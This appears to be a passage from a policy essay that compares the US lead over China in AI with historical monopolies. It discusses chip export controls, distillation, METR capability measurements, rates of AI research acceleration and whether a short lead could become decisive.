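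But chips are easier to obtain indirectly than uranium was. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The American government has also been less consistent than Groves was. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

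The comparison between plutonium and computing power fails most clearly on the amount required. A country with enough plutonium for one bomb could test it, but AI has no such threshold. More computing power generally produces a better model, and improved methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach any given level. A chip shortage is therefore less of an obstacle to matching a slightly older model than to overtaking the leader or serving millions of customers. The Soviet uranium shortage similarly threatened the size of the later arsenal more than the date of the first test.

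Distillation weakens the chip controls much as the stolen implosion design weakened the uranium embargo, because both let the follower do more with what it has. But Anthropic points out that laboratories need a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively, so tighter chip controls would hamper distillation.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two to three months while the United States was tightening its controls. This is good evidence that the controls did not stop China from catching up, but they may still have slowed it, since nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them.

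### Know-how and stealth

Training a frontier model takes tacit knowledge, as building a stealth aircraft does, and even a leader can get stuck. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. gw treats this as common knowledge in the industry and offers little proof. If gw is right, plenty of money, chips and experienced staff were not enough to solve an engineering problem quickly.

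However, a model is easier to reproduce than an aircraft. A developer needs only one successful training run and can then copy the model exactly, whereas every stealth fighter needs the same careful manufacture and maintenance. Followers can also use earlier models to help with the engineering, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use American models in their own research.

The comparison with stealth works much better for the factories that make the chips. Their know-how is spread across thousands of people and many specialised suppliers, and China has not mastered it despite large state programmes that began well before the export controls. If the know-how behind AI proves as hard to copy as stealth did, it will probably be because chipmaking is so hard to copy.

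### Unreleased models and Ultra

AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that the companies run their models with vastly more computing power than the public can. Like Ultra, an unreleased model can help its owner without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

AI companies guard their methods but say a good deal about what they have achieved, whereas Bletchley Park had no customers or investors to attract and strong reasons to hide its existence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers",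 but METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

In November, OpenAI instead published years of data on its pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent.

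Ultra was also fragile in a way that most AI capabilities are not. Germany could have ended it by changing its ciphers, whereas a company that learns of a rival's unreleased model can only try to build one as good. The exception is hacking, because an unknown flaw in widely used software is valuable to an attacker only until somebody repairs it. Anthropic chose to have such flaws repaired. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that wanted to use the same model for espionage would, like the codebreakers at Bletchley, have to exploit what it knew without alerting the target.

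### Why calendar time can mislead

Three months is a small fraction of the four years the atomic monopoly lasted, but AI changes much faster than bombs did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, a lead of *m* months would span about *m* / 3.6 doublings.

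| Lead | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | 49 | 13.6 | About 12,500 times |
| American lead that Anthropic thinks policy could secure | 12 to 24 | 3.3 to 6.7 | 10 to 100 times |
| Open-weight gap in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 3 to 4 times |
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |

By this count, a four-year lead in AI would be enormous, while the present lead over open-weight models is less than one doubling. The first row is far beyond what anyone can measure. The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and 12,500 times that is about 170 years of full-time work for one person.

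The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first data, for 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 49 months would bring seven doublings, or 128-fold growth. The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. In the January version of the test, described in METR (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

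A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as powerful. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how blurred that boundary is. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length also does not measure the amount of work done. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because many copies of a model could divide them up. A longer horizon means that a model can keep harder work on course, and the value of that varies. Going from one minute to two may change very little, while a step that lets a model finish a project without supervision could be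 worth far more than double.

The tests also favour software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

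Even under a monopoly, a capability can double repeatedly without giving its holder much political leverage. The American atomic stockpile doubled more than six times between 1945 and 1949, but it gave Truman little help over Prague or Berlin.

### Whether a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence* he argued that a lead of months could be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the first project would complete this change before the second had properly begun it. He thought several projects would probably advance together if the change took decades, and that either outcome was possible if it took months or years.

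This argument does not depend on the lead getting longer. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. While abilities double every 3.6 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.8. If AI sped up research until abilities doubled every month, the same three-month lead would be a factor of 8, and if they doubled every week, about 8,000. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) notes that two widely read works, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, also explore how rapid progress could make a small initial lead decisive.

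Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT and contributed to the strategy of slowing China down by restricting chips.

Asia Society objects that AI has no finish line and that competitors will replicate each advance. It cites the atomic monopoly, which lasted "just four years". That example is weak evidence against Bostrom, because an atomic bomb could not help design a better one. None of the six historical monopolies sped up its holder's research as AI might, so none can show what would happen if AI did.

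*Decisive Economic Advantage* simulated a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 per cent of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Where AI improved itself, this typically took about ten years, and about three at the quickest. A follower that reacted once the leader's income was five times its own could usually prevent this outcome if the leader was relying on investment in hardware, but succeeded in only 12 per cent of the cases driven by self-improving AI. These percentages depend on the assumptions chosen and concern income rather than military power, but the simulations suggest that even a runaway lead would usually take years to become overwhelming.

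The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative economic effects to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, which can move only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories also took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to reorganise buildings and work around them. On this view, rivals would close a three-month lead long before its holder could do much with it. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, similarly compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The early American atomic force fits this view well, because it was short of bombs, aircraft and trained crews.

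The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. They can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers, regulators or the military, and the process Bostrom describes requires little more than that to begin.

Anthropic takes a position between these two. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, but thinks a larger American lead would be very valuable and that policy could produce one. If the United States stopped chip smuggling, restricted remote access and deterred distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". China would then match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. Without such measures, Anthropic expects Chinese models to stay a few months behind. These policies would hurt Anthropic's competitors. A 24-month lead would also be longer than any that analysts have measured over open-weight models since 2023.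 The uranium embargo, a comparable attempt to deny a rival its main material, probably gained about a year.

Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. Each could lead in different areas, with American companies providing the most advanced services and Chinese companies spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races between the two countries, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Kahl's forecast fits the historical cases, in which monopolies translated unevenly into influence, but it assumes that no single area, such as automated AI research, will determine who leads in the others.

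### Whether faster progress has favoured the leaders

AI seems to have sped up AI research in 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

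Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the removed evidence, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to have this effect. In a simple model,

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, labour has to quadruple for methods to improve twice as fast. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so Cotra thinks they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. That requires 4 to 9 times the labour, or about 10 times after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

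Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that capabilities will then explode. Automated research could still run short of computing power for experiments, and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs. If computing power becomes the limit, companies with more of it will have the advantage.

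Measured leads offer a rough test of whether only the leaders have sped up. Suppose a follower was four months behind in October 2025 and kept its old pace for a year while the leaders doubled theirs. By October 2026 the follower would have reached the level the leaders passed in February, leaving it eight months behind. Even if the leaders had sped up by only 1.3 times, the gap would have grown to nearly six months. But the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December, so the followers must have sped up too, at least relative to the leaders' released models.

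One plausible reason is that followers can use the leaders' published models in their research, learn from their releases and distil their outputs. Another is that some of the acceleration came from methods that everyone now has. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which several companies had developed within months of one another.

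The test cannot detect a lead that the companies keep secret. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included, and no outsider can compare those with what Z.ai or Moonshot has internally.

The data that companies have begun to publish on pretraining do not fill this gap. They record *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by 0.156 a year. AI assistance may be part of the reason, but gw attributes the change to OpenAI finally solving its pretraining problems and applying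 two years of accumulated research at once. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two curves cannot show which company is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and on how each model divides it into pieces.
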